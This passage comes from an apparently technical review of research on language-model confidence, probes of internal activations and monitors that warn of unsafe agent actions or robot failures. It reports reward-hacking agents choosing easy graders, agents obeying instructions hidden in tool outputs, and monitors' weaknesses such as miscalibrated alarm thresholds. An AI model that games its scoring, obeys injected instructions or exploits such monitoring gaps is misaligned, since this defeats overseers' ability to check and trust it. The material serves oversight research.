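The models' stated confidence also did not match their choices. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive when p is above 67%. A model that was really 90% confident should therefore always answer. But when the models stated a confidence of 90 or more, they declined to answer 27% of the time.

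The researchers then compared the five-label format with a probe and with the agreement between ten sampled answers. The probe had learned to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, not whether they were right. The table covers 842 questions for which all three measures were available. Resolution measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels lie from the overall success rate, so higher is better.

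| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best expected calibration error (ECE) but the worst Brier score. After calibration, it mostly stayed near the average success rate of 28%, so it came closest to forecasting 28% for every answer. That constant forecast would have an ECE of 0 but also a resolution of 0, because it wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

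The probe results also need to be compared with what the wording of the input alone can predict. On factual questions, probes began to work very early, on average 7% of the way through the network's layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, the probe at that point did no better than a classifier that used only the words in the question. Later layers added information, although the researchers had kept only cases where some layer beat the word-based classifier.

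### When and where confidence forms

A model might work out its confidence before anyone asks for it, or only when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model read a trivia question with its own earlier answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The researchers focused on the line break right after the answer. Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so those at the line break can't reflect the request that follows.

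Adding a "high confidence" direction to the activations at the line break raised the confidence rating the model gave later, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Replacing these activations with ones from a low-confidence question also lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Making the same changes one token later had no effect. The model had therefore formed at least part of its confidence before the request for a rating.

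The researchers also blocked the flow of information between tokens. When the token that produces the rating could no longer access the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. Most ratings stayed the same in both cases, so the model probably has other routes for the same information.

The stored confidence also reflects more than how easily the model produced its answer. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

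Probes could also decode confidence at several positions where changing the activations did not affect the rating, so the model did not appear to use the information there.

### The causal study of confidence and abstention

These experiments changed what the model reported, but what a model reports may have no connection with what it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-phase experiment on a simple choice, whether to answer a question or abstain.

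In Phase 1, GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, with no option to abstain, and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. To calibrate it, they divided the model's raw scores for the options by 4.1, a number they fitted on separate questions, before turning the scores into probabilities. With only two options, this would lower a confidence of 98% to 72%. They also showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".

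In phase 2, the model saw the same questions but was free to abstain, which was listed as a fifth option. It was warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence in phase 1 predicted when it would abstain. In the fitted curve, the chance of abstaining was 50% when confidence was about 77%, and each rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered that chance by about 12 points.

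In phase 3, the researchers altered a model's activations. They needed access to those activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which this preference was slight, then subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a direction. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so this direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then added or subtracted the direction while the model answered 500 other questions. Without any change, the model abstained on 28.2% of them.

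| Strongest change | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | About 14% |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | About 43% |

In phase 4, the researchers told each model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the model's phase 1 confidence had effects of similar size on whether it abstained. But the model was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most often at a threshold of 100%.

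### Alternative explanations for the abstentions

A model could abstain on hard or obscure questions without using any estimate of its own success. Kumaran and colleagues therefore checked how well other properties of the questions predicted GPT-4o's choices in phase 2. The table gives the pseudo-R² of each predictor, which is 0 for a useless one and higher for better ones.

| Predictor | How the researchers measured it | Pseudo-R² |
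|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Calibrated probability of the chosen option | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | GPT-4o's average accuracy over 20 runs | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording | Ten features of a numerical summary of the question | 0.017 |
| Available knowledge | Similarity between the question and Wikipedia text | 0.005 |

With all the predictors in one model, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. The other predictors are therefore poor explanations for the link between confidence and abstention. The controls were imperfect, since the ten features captured only 23% of the variation in the summaries and the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of questions. Even confidence left much of the variation in abstention unexplained.

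The results are also evidence against Gemma having hidden information about the right answer. A probe on Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, no better than the 0.62 for calibrated confidence. Any further information about correctness in those activations did not help predict abstention.

General disruption is unlikely to explain phase 3, because opposite changes to the activations had opposite effects. In a similar experiment on another model, Qwen3-4B, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that random directions had no effect on abstention.

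The phase 3 direction might represent a tendency to abstain instead of an estimate of being right. The researchers built it from the difference between the model's preferences for its best answer and for abstaining, so it was likely to affect abstention whatever else it represented. They attribute 67% of its effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% is weak evidence that the direction represents an estimate of success. Gemma abstains whenever abstaining is the most probable option, so shifting probability away from abstaining is almost the same as deciding not to abstain.

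### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, tested this alternative more directly. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided whether to commit to each answer or replace it with "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

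This difference alone could arise if the models committed to every answer above some level of confidence. The decision would then follow directly from the confidence rating, while correctness would also depend on errors in the rating. So Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the calibrated answer probabilities could predict. In models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at about chance (median 0.49). Stated confidence therefore includes something that affects commitment but, judging by the answer probabilities, is unrelated to being right.

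Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. Two probes read the activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. One predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The probes' directions were almost at right angles, so moving the activations along one would barely change the other's readout. Kumaran also altered the activations along a direction for stated confidence, after removing its overlap with the answer probabilities, and this changed how often the model abstained.

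An overseer could train a very accurate probe for whether a model will stand by its answer and mistake it for a probe of whether the answer is right. The probe would be useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but it would give false reassurance when the model was ready to commit to a wrong answer.

### Ignorance and chance

A model may be 50% confident because the outcome is random or because it lacks information. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no further training data or context can improve on 50% when predicting whether a fair coin will land heads. A model might also give 50% when asked which of two obscure towns is further north, but a map would settle that question. In that case, an overseer should tell the agent to look up the answer.

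*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The method compares forecasts from many hypothetical versions of a model that all fit the training data. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50% forecast and 0 for certainty. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual forecasts. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the aleatoric part.

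| Question | Forecasts of the versions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | All say 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Obscure towns | Half say 100%, half say 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

When researchers have only one version of a language model, they need another way to label its uncertainty as ignorance or chance. Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. Only one continuation is right after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but many could follow "Vänern is". When a small model was uncertain about the next token, the researchers attributed its uncertainty to ignorance if the larger model was almost sure, and to chance if the larger model was similarly uncertain.

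Linear probes on the small model's activations separated uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to chance, with an AUROC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on code. The researchers compared tokens on which the small model was about equally uncertain, so the probes couldn't rely on its overall uncertainty. However, they made the task easier by leaving out intermediate cases. They also labeled uncertainty about a fact as chance when neither model knew the fact.

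They also tried a test that needs no labels. They put one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt and asked it to continue the same text. A model that lacks a fact should tend to repeat the guess, as if someone had told it the answer, while a model facing many reasonable continuations should remain uncertain. The test distinguished the two cases better than chance.

Newer work has looked for more specific causes of uncertainty. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) found that a linear boundary separates a model's activations for clear medical questions from those for ambiguous ones. *U-Space* (2026) compared activations for pairs of prompts designed to produce ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence or general doubt without naming them. When the researchers translated the differences into words, they got "ambiguous" for ambiguity, "controversial" for conflicting evidence and "unable"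 for missing information.

Uncertainty from ambiguity and uncertainty from ignorance may still overlap inside a model. Hager and colleagues found that probes trained on ambiguous questions were a poor substitute for probes trained on artificial ignorance, but outperformed an ordinary probe in 8 settings.

In most of this work, "chance" refers to unclear questions or text that could continue in several ways. An agent choosing a gamble faces random outcomes even when the question is clear, so a probe for ambiguity might miss action B's 1% chance of losing 90.

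### The cost of being wrong

Like the value readouts for success or failure, even a perfectly accurate confidence estimate leaves out how bad a failure would be. If a coding assistant has a 95% chance of completing a task, the CVaR at 5% is the average result of its failures, which could be a wasted minute or the loss of a customer's records.

The confidence an agent needs before acting depends on how bad failure would be relative to how good success would be. If success is worth 1, failure is worth −L and doing nothing is worth 0, acting has a positive expected value only when the chance of success is above L / (1 + L).

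| Cost of failure | Minimum chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

In phase 4 of the causal study, the researchers supplied the threshold themselves, so the models did not have to work it out from possible losses. Ghosh and colleagues penalized errors, but the penalty was always 2. Neither experiment shows that a model becomes more cautious as potential losses grow.

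High stakes also require very precise confidence estimates. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth −500, the expected value of acting is about −4 at a 99% chance of success and about +0.5 at 99.9%. A readout that is typically wrong by several percentage points is too imprecise to distinguish these cases.

Success at a task doesn't rule out harm. An assistant might fix a fault correctly but publish a password along with the new code. If researchers label runs only by whether the fault is gone, a correctness probe will learn to count this run as a success.

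## Signals of danger inside acting agents

An agent that uses tools can do harm through a tool call that contains no harmful words, such as a payment the user never approved. Its overseer needs to know whether each action is unsafe before the agent takes it, and a robot's overseer needs to know whether the robot is about to fail. Researchers have trained probes to give both kinds of warning. Most of these probes output a danger score rather than a probability of harm.

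### Unsafe tool calls

Developers often screen agents with a guard model, a separate language model that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested three open guard models on two kinds of danger in an agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, tool calls and results. The two kinds are harmful content, which is visible in the words themselves, and unsafe tool use, which depends on how an action fits its context, such as what the user authorised or which tool receives the data.

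To isolate unsafe tool use, the researchers used 180 pairs of trajectories with identical messages and final actions, changing only the description of the called tool. In one pair, the agent passes a user's Twitter username and password to a login tool. The safe version of the tool names its two inputs "username" and "password" and describes them, while the unsafe version names them "u" and "p" and doesn't specify which input should receive the password. For harmful content, the researchers used 258 pairs in which both trajectories had the same scenario and tools. In one pair, the agent refuses to explain how to weaponise a drone in one trajectory and explains it in the other.

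A useful guard should score the unsafe member of each pair higher, which random guessing would do half the time. The guards' output scores ranked more than 70% of the harmful-content pairs correctly, but did no better than chance on pairs involving unsafe tool use.

The activations distinguished the pairs much better. At each layer, Jiao and Anderson subtracted the average activations for safe trajectories from the average for unsafe ones, then tested the resulting direction on held-out pairs. It ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly inside the guard models and up to 98% inside general-purpose language models. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the last layer, where a guard produces its answer.

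To test whether the direction merely detected a badly written tool description anywhere in the input, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. In Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, the direction ranked 98.1% of the real edits above the originals but only 54.4% of the edits to uncalled tools, so the network does connect the description to the action. The researchers did not rerun the trajectories after the edits, so "unsafe" means only that the agent used a dangerously vague tool, not that anything went wrong. A direction that detected vague tools in use would pass these tests without estimating any chance of harm.

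The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly at right angles in most layers. Noisy estimates could also produce this result, so the researchers estimated each direction twice, from separate halves of its pairs. The two estimates of each direction agreed well, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama (1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle). Each direction also ranked pairs of the other kind less accurately than pairs of its own kind. These models therefore don't seem to have a single "danger" direction, and a probe trained only on harmful requests could miss an unauthorised payment.

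### TACIT on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

Jiao and Anderson then built a detector called TACIT, which applies a probe to a frozen language model as the model reads a trajectory. They trained TACIT on six benchmarks and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B.

| Detector | Benchmarks included in TACIT's training | Benchmarks left out of its training |
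|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B, the best guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT with one linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

Most of TACIT's lead disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the single probe scored 58.3 on them, below the guard's score. The researchers also fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B on the same training data to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and it scored about 84 on the familiar benchmarks. TACIT's large lead there therefore comes more from training on similar examples than from reading activations, although the probe takes far less compute to train.

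TACIT reads a network that receives the finished trajectory as text, and this network need not be the agent that acted. One benchmark consists of trajectories from other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. A high score therefore shows that a second network can detect danger afterwards, but not that the agent had detected it when it acted.

### Probes on the agent's own activations

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) probed the acting agent itself. They ran three small language models in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop, and recorded activations at the end of each of the agent's first six actions. They used linear probes to predict from these activations whether the agent would eventually fail. After one action, the probes were at least as accurate as a monitor of the agent's behaviour was two or three rounds later.

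Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop attempts early when they were likely to fail. With thresholds meant to let 90% of successful attempts finish, this cut the text the models generated by up to 60%. The behaviour monitor was deliberately simple, with inputs such as token probabilities and the number of error messages. Its inputs did not include the task description, so the probes' early advantage over the monitor may come partly from recognising hard tasks.

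An agent may cause harm if it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data its tools return. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied such attacks using the AgentDojo test. The probes read a Qwen2.5-7B agent's activations after it had received a hidden instruction and before its next action, and predicted whether it would carry the instruction out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs.

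Gao then used separate data to set an alarm threshold that allowed false alarms in at most 5% of cases, each consisting of ten attempts at the same task. This probe detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while the threshold needed to meet a strict limit on false alarms depends on the few safe runs with the highest scores. Repeated checks make the limit harder to meet. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a safe task with ten independent checks has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one.

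The thresholds also transferred poorly to new tasks. Gao aimed for false alarms in no more than 10% of cases, but the main probe raised them in 18.7%. That probe ranked cases with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.79 for a monitor that used only the visible text and forecasts from a larger language model. Combining the two gave no improvement. Gao points out that activations contain no information about the outcome that the full input lacks, though they can make that information easier to extract.

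Other probes detect narrower signs of trouble. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that probes on middle layers detected incorrect tool calls, including types of error absent from their training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a probe that assigns a risk tier to an agent's next tool call, so that a controller can allow it, block it or send it for review. The tier doesn't give the chance of harm. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used chat models' activations at the first generated token to forecast whether the full response would be harmful, with weaker results on unfamiliar datasets.

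### Reward-hacking activation and context

A reward-hacking agent exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the intended task. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied whether an internal sign of this tendency predicts the agent's next action. They fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on different proportions of reward-hacking examples, then put them in a text-based household game with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader. A classifier trained on activations from the versions with the lowest and highest proportions scored each token of the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1 for reward hacking.

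| Share of reward-hacking examples in training | Average score | Steps on which the agent chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 22.5% |
| All | 0.97 | 1.0% |

The version with the highest score rarely took the shortcut, so the score cannot be a direct measure of the chance of an exploit. Wilhelm and Kao interpret it as a state whose meaning depends on context. An agent inclined to cheat will do nothing wrong if the game offers no way to cheat. They therefore estimated the chance that the next action would be risky as

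p = σ(w·z + v·c + b)

where σ is the logistic function and w, v and b are fitted as in a linear probe. The list z contains internal signals, namely the reward-hacking score and the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The list c describes the situation, including the step number, the previous action and whether a shortcut is available.

Context helped predict bad actions, a broad category that includes invalid moves and made up 53% of steps. AUROC rose from 0.57 with the reward-hacking score alone to 0.67 with all predictors. For explicit exploits, which made up 2.5% of steps, AUROC was 0.77 with the score alone and 0.76 with all predictors. The evidence that context matters for exploits therefore comes mainly from the differences between versions rather than from better predictions.

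The exploit forecasts may also depend on those differences. Judging by the rates in the table, about three-quarters of the exploits came from the version trained on 50% reward-hacking examples, so a monitor could do well just by recognising that version. When the researchers subtracted the score's direction from the activations, exploits became less common in some of the mixed versions, though not in every setting. This is some evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

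### Robots that are about to fail

Most recent work on predicting robot failure uses vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict failure from these models' final-layer activations, labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure. Across four combinations of robot model and simulator, the better version averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on tasks left out of training. The best method that only measured distances to stored activations from past successes and failures reached 0.74 on the unfamiliar tasks.

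These AUROC figures use the highest score in the whole run, so a warning counts even if it comes after the mistake. Gu and colleagues illustrate two failed runs on a real robot in which the alarm sounded after the robot had frozen or dropped the object. They also marked when failures happened in simulated runs, and concluded that SAFE could potentially raise the alarm before those failures.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured how much time an alarm leaves for rescue. They saved states from OpenVLA, an open robot model, during runs of up to 520 steps, and restarted the simulator from each state several times. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the robot succeeded in at most about 10% of these continuations. Their predictor used activations averaged over the previous 40 steps and broken down into simpler features by a second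 network.

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The predictor's AUROC was 0.81 over all moments but 0.71 before the point of no return. Some of that 0.71 could come from recognising the task, since the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task and 12% at another. The predictor used activations from the first layer, at positions that represent the camera image, so a predictor trained directly on the image might do as well. The researchers compared theirs only with a baseline that ignores all input.

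Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a probe only on the part of each failed run before the mistake. They reasoned that training on activations from after a mistake would make a probe recognize failure itself rather than what leads to it. They measured the share of failures caught by the time of the mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% or less. On a skill absent from training, the new probe scored 39% and the stronger version of SAFE scored 30%. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, they scored 26% and 25% respectively, so neither was far above chance.

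Podolinsky and colleagues also chose alarm thresholds to limit both false alarms and missed failures. The method set no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 trials because the data could not support the requested limits. When it did set one, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of trials, depending on how strict the limit was.

An overseer may not need a robot's activations to forecast whether it will succeed. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that, if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the policy's value function is the success forecast with the lowest expected Brier score. They therefore trained their predictors by temporal-difference learning. A predictor given only the robot model's action probabilities matched or beat the original SAFE, which reads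 activations. As with a probe, the predictor's accuracy is not evidence that the robot had made the same estimate.

### Converting a danger score into a probability

A network can detect that a situation resembles past disasters without estimating how often such situations end badly. Training often removes information about that frequency by balancing safe and unsafe examples. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each real-robot task, and Jiao and Anderson gave safe and unsafe trajectories equal weight. A score of 0.9 from a probe trained this way means a 90% chance of danger only if half of all real cases are dangerous.

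If the score s is calibrated on the training data, an overseer can correct it for the real base rate:

real odds = s / (1 − s) × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π is the share of dangerous cases in real use, π₀ is their share in training after any weighting, and the odds are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety.

If a probe trained on equal numbers of exploits and ordinary actions gives an action a score of 0.9, activations like these are nine times as common among exploits as among ordinary actions. In Wilhelm and Kao's game, exploits made up 184 of 7,322 steps, or 2.5%. The odds that the action is an exploit are therefore 9 × 0.025 / 0.975 = 0.23, and the probability is 0.23 / 1.23, or about 19%.

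That 19% is an average over all five versions of the agent. The same score would convert to about 72% for the version that chose the easy grader on 22.5% of steps, and to 0.9% for the version trained without reward-hacking examples, which chose it on 0.1% of steps. An overseer who doesn't know which version is running cannot tell which figure applies.

The correction also assumes that both dangerous and safe cases in real use resemble their counterparts in training. Gao's false alarm rate rose well above its intended limit on new tasks, which suggests that this assumption can fail. The formula also needs a base rate, and nobody has a reliable one for a disaster that has never happened.

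Some scores need a different adjustment before they can be read as probabilities. *HELM* (2026) trains a separate network to predict whether a robot will fail within five steps, and counts each failure four times in the loss. This multiplies the predicted odds of failure by four, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to a real probability of 50%. One version of SAFE adds up its outputs over the run, so its score can exceed 1 and has to be matched to observed outcomes.

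Base rates also determine how far to trust an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that an alarm is real:

P(failure given an alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of runs that fail, D is the share of failures that trigger an alarm and F is the share of successful runs that trigger one. With Rogers and colleagues' threshold of 0.7, counting only alarms before the point of no return, D is 55% and F is 25%. About 48% of their robot's runs failed, so roughly two-thirds of these alarms would be real. If the robot failed in only 1% of runs, the same detection rates would make about 2% of them real.

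A corrected probability still doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe goes a little further by predicting which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp. They suggest that an operator respond to the riskiest of the three types the probe rates most likely. That would give some idea of severity, but the probe doesn't estimate the size of the loss.

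### Hazard predictors outside the agent

An overseer can also forecast danger without reading the agent's internal states. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. The model keeps a running summary of the agent's actions and observations and uses it to predict the state that would follow the next proposed action. From that prediction it computes one score for immediate hazard and another for danger building up over several steps. The system then lets the action proceed, holds it or blocks it.

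The second score is meant for sequences of harmless-looking steps, such as finding a confidential file, moving it to a shared folder and then creating a public link. In tests on dangerous sequences of this kind, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time. In a live test with agents, it had a safety rate of 73% while preserving 90% of task performance.

DreamGuard's second score is not a probability either. In training, a step that comes k steps before a hazard gets the target

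e^(−(k − 1)/ρ)

where the designers choose ρ, which sets how quickly the target shrinks with distance. With ρ = 5, a step six steps before a hazard gets a target of 0.37, even though in that training example the hazard certainly followed. The score therefore mixes the chance of a hazard with how soon it would come. Lin and colleagues also describe two earlier systems, SafetyDrift and ProbGuard, that do estimate the probability of a future violation, using safety states that people define by hand.

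None of these systems measures the agent's own estimate of risk. Suppose two agents have the same history and propose the same command, which will delete a database. One internally predicts the deletion and goes ahead anyway, while the other does not predict it. DreamGuard receives the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot tell the agents apart.

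## Checking a stated risk judgement against the internal readout

Suppose an overseer asks both of those agents how likely the command is to delete the database, and both answer "very unlikely". The agent that never predicted the deletion is sincerely mistaken, while the other is contradicting its own estimate. An overseer who could read their internal estimates could tell the two apart, but a statement and a readout can also differ for reasons other than dishonesty.

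### Steps of the comparison

Take a coding assistant that is about to run a command on a company's servers. A fair comparison has four steps:

1. The overseer defines one event and one time limit, such as "running this command will destroy at least one customer record within 24 hours".
2. The overseer records the assistant's activations just before it runs the command. In a copy of the conversation, the overseer asks for the probability of the event. Using a copy prevents the question from influencing what the assistant does.
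3. Using past cases with known outcomes, the overseer fits one correction for the probe's scores and another for the stated probabilities. Both corrections use the same cases.
4. On new cases, the overseer examines those where the corrected numbers differ most, and also a random sample of cases where they agree, since both numbers can be wrong in the same way.

In step 2, the activations recorded before the question can't show how the question affects the assistant's answer. The question may make the assistant consider the risk for the first time. A second recording, taken just before the assistant writes its number, would show whether the readout changed after the question.

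Step 3 matters because researchers usually fit the probe to outcomes but have not done the same for the assistant's stated probabilities. Suppose commands that the assistant calls a 10% risk go wrong 3% of the time. Compared with a calibrated probe, its raw statements would look wrong in almost every case, even if it ranked the commands perfectly. A common correction is isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with an observed frequency and never maps a higher stated probability to a lower frequency. A danger score also needs a correction for the real base rate before it can serve as the readout.

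Log odds measure disagreement about small risks better than percentage points do. If an agent states a risk of 0.1% and the readout is 2%, they differ by only 1.9 percentage points, but the readout is twenty times as high. The difference in log odds is 3.0, compared with 0.4 between 50% and 60%. However, log odds also magnify errors in the readout, and nobody has shown that a probe can accurately read such a small risk in a single case.

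### A forecasting model and its probe

Sarfati and colleagues compared stated probabilities with internal readouts in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained by its developers to forecast news events. Most questions came with several news articles. The model reasoned in writing, gave a short answer, such as the name of a court, and stated the probability p that this answer was right. Under the scoring rule in its instructions, a right answer scored −(1 − p)² and a wrong one scored −1 − p². As with the Brier loss, an accurate p gives the best expected score, so the model could not improve its expected score by exaggerating.

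The model was still overconfident. About 37% of its answers were right, but its stated confidence averaged about 50%. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, its answers to the same question varied much more, but its average stated confidence hardly changed.

The probe learned to predict whether an answer would be right. It used activations from layer 21, recorded up to the end of the written reasoning. The test covered 302 questions with ten answers each.

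| Measure | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| AUROC | 0.756 | 0.758 |

The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities but ranked the answers no better. Most of the calibration gap came from high stated probabilities. Answers the model gave a 0.93 chance of being right were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Anyone with past outcomes could adjust the stated probabilities to match these rates, and doing so across the full range might close much of the gap, though Sarfati and colleagues did not test this on this model. Their result shows that the stated probabilities need rescaling, but it doesn't show that the activations contain a better forecast.

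The probe remained better calibrated on unfamiliar sources, with an ECE of 0.064 versus 0.089 on sports questions and 0.140 versus 0.178 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera. Its results on the main test may be slightly inflated, because the researchers compared three types of probe at 36 layers and seven positions and seem to have chosen the best one by its score on the same test questions.

The input alone might also explain part of the probe's success. The model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles contained the answer, and on 26% to 33% when they did not. A probe could score well just by detecting whether the articles contained the answer. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. A baseline trained on the prompt text would show how much of the probe's performance depends on what the model computes.

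### Recalibrated statements

The case for the probe is stronger in two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Sarfati and colleagues trained the probes on about 12,000 answers to forecasting questions, without changing the models.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

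The researchers cut off the probe's input before the final answer, but the models sometimes wrote an answer or a probability earlier, in their reasoning, where the probe could pick it up. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 of the 2,960 test answers had a usable stated probability and no drafted answer in the reasoning. On those, the probe's AUROC lead over the stated probabilities was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so there may be no real lead. For GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers removed the answers whose reasoning contained a probability. The lead on the remaining 1,747 was 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149), and rescaling the stated probabilities can't close that gap.

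In a mathematics test, the researchers did recalibrate the statements. They used a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence, and tested it on 145 competition problems with four answers each. The probe, trained on a different set of problems, ranked the answers better than the best alternative (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865), but the recalibrated statements had the lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143). The paper also lists the difference in ECE as 0.040, which doesn't match those figures. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe did better on both measures, but the alternative there was the model's token probabilities, not its statements.

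How well recalibration works depends on how closely new questions resemble those used to fit it. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared recalibrated statements with a probe on factual questions. They fitted both on the TriviaQA question set and applied them to three others. The table gives the ECE for Qwen3-14B.

| Source of the confidence | New TriviaQA questions | Average of the other three sets |
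|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Recalibrated statement | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.056 |

On familiar questions, recalibration removed the probe's advantage, but on the other sets the recalibrated statements were about five times as far off as the probe. The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 26% of the others, so a correction that turned "90% sure" into the right number for trivia gave numbers that were far too high elsewhere. The probe's error was smaller on those sets because its scores fell along with the model's accuracy.

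An overseer faces the same problem when an agent moves to a new kind of task. If the overseer fitted the correction to routine commands, a gap between the agent's statement and the readout on an unusual command may arise only because the correction no longer fits. Probes have this problem too. Xi and colleagues found that their trivia probe still ranked answers usefully on competition-style mathematics, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

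### Removing a news article

Sarfati and colleagues also checked whether the forecaster's written reasoning reflects the evidence behind its forecasts. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and averaged the model's stated probability over three new answers. In 460 of 1,303 removals, the average moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those 460, the written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the full set of articles.

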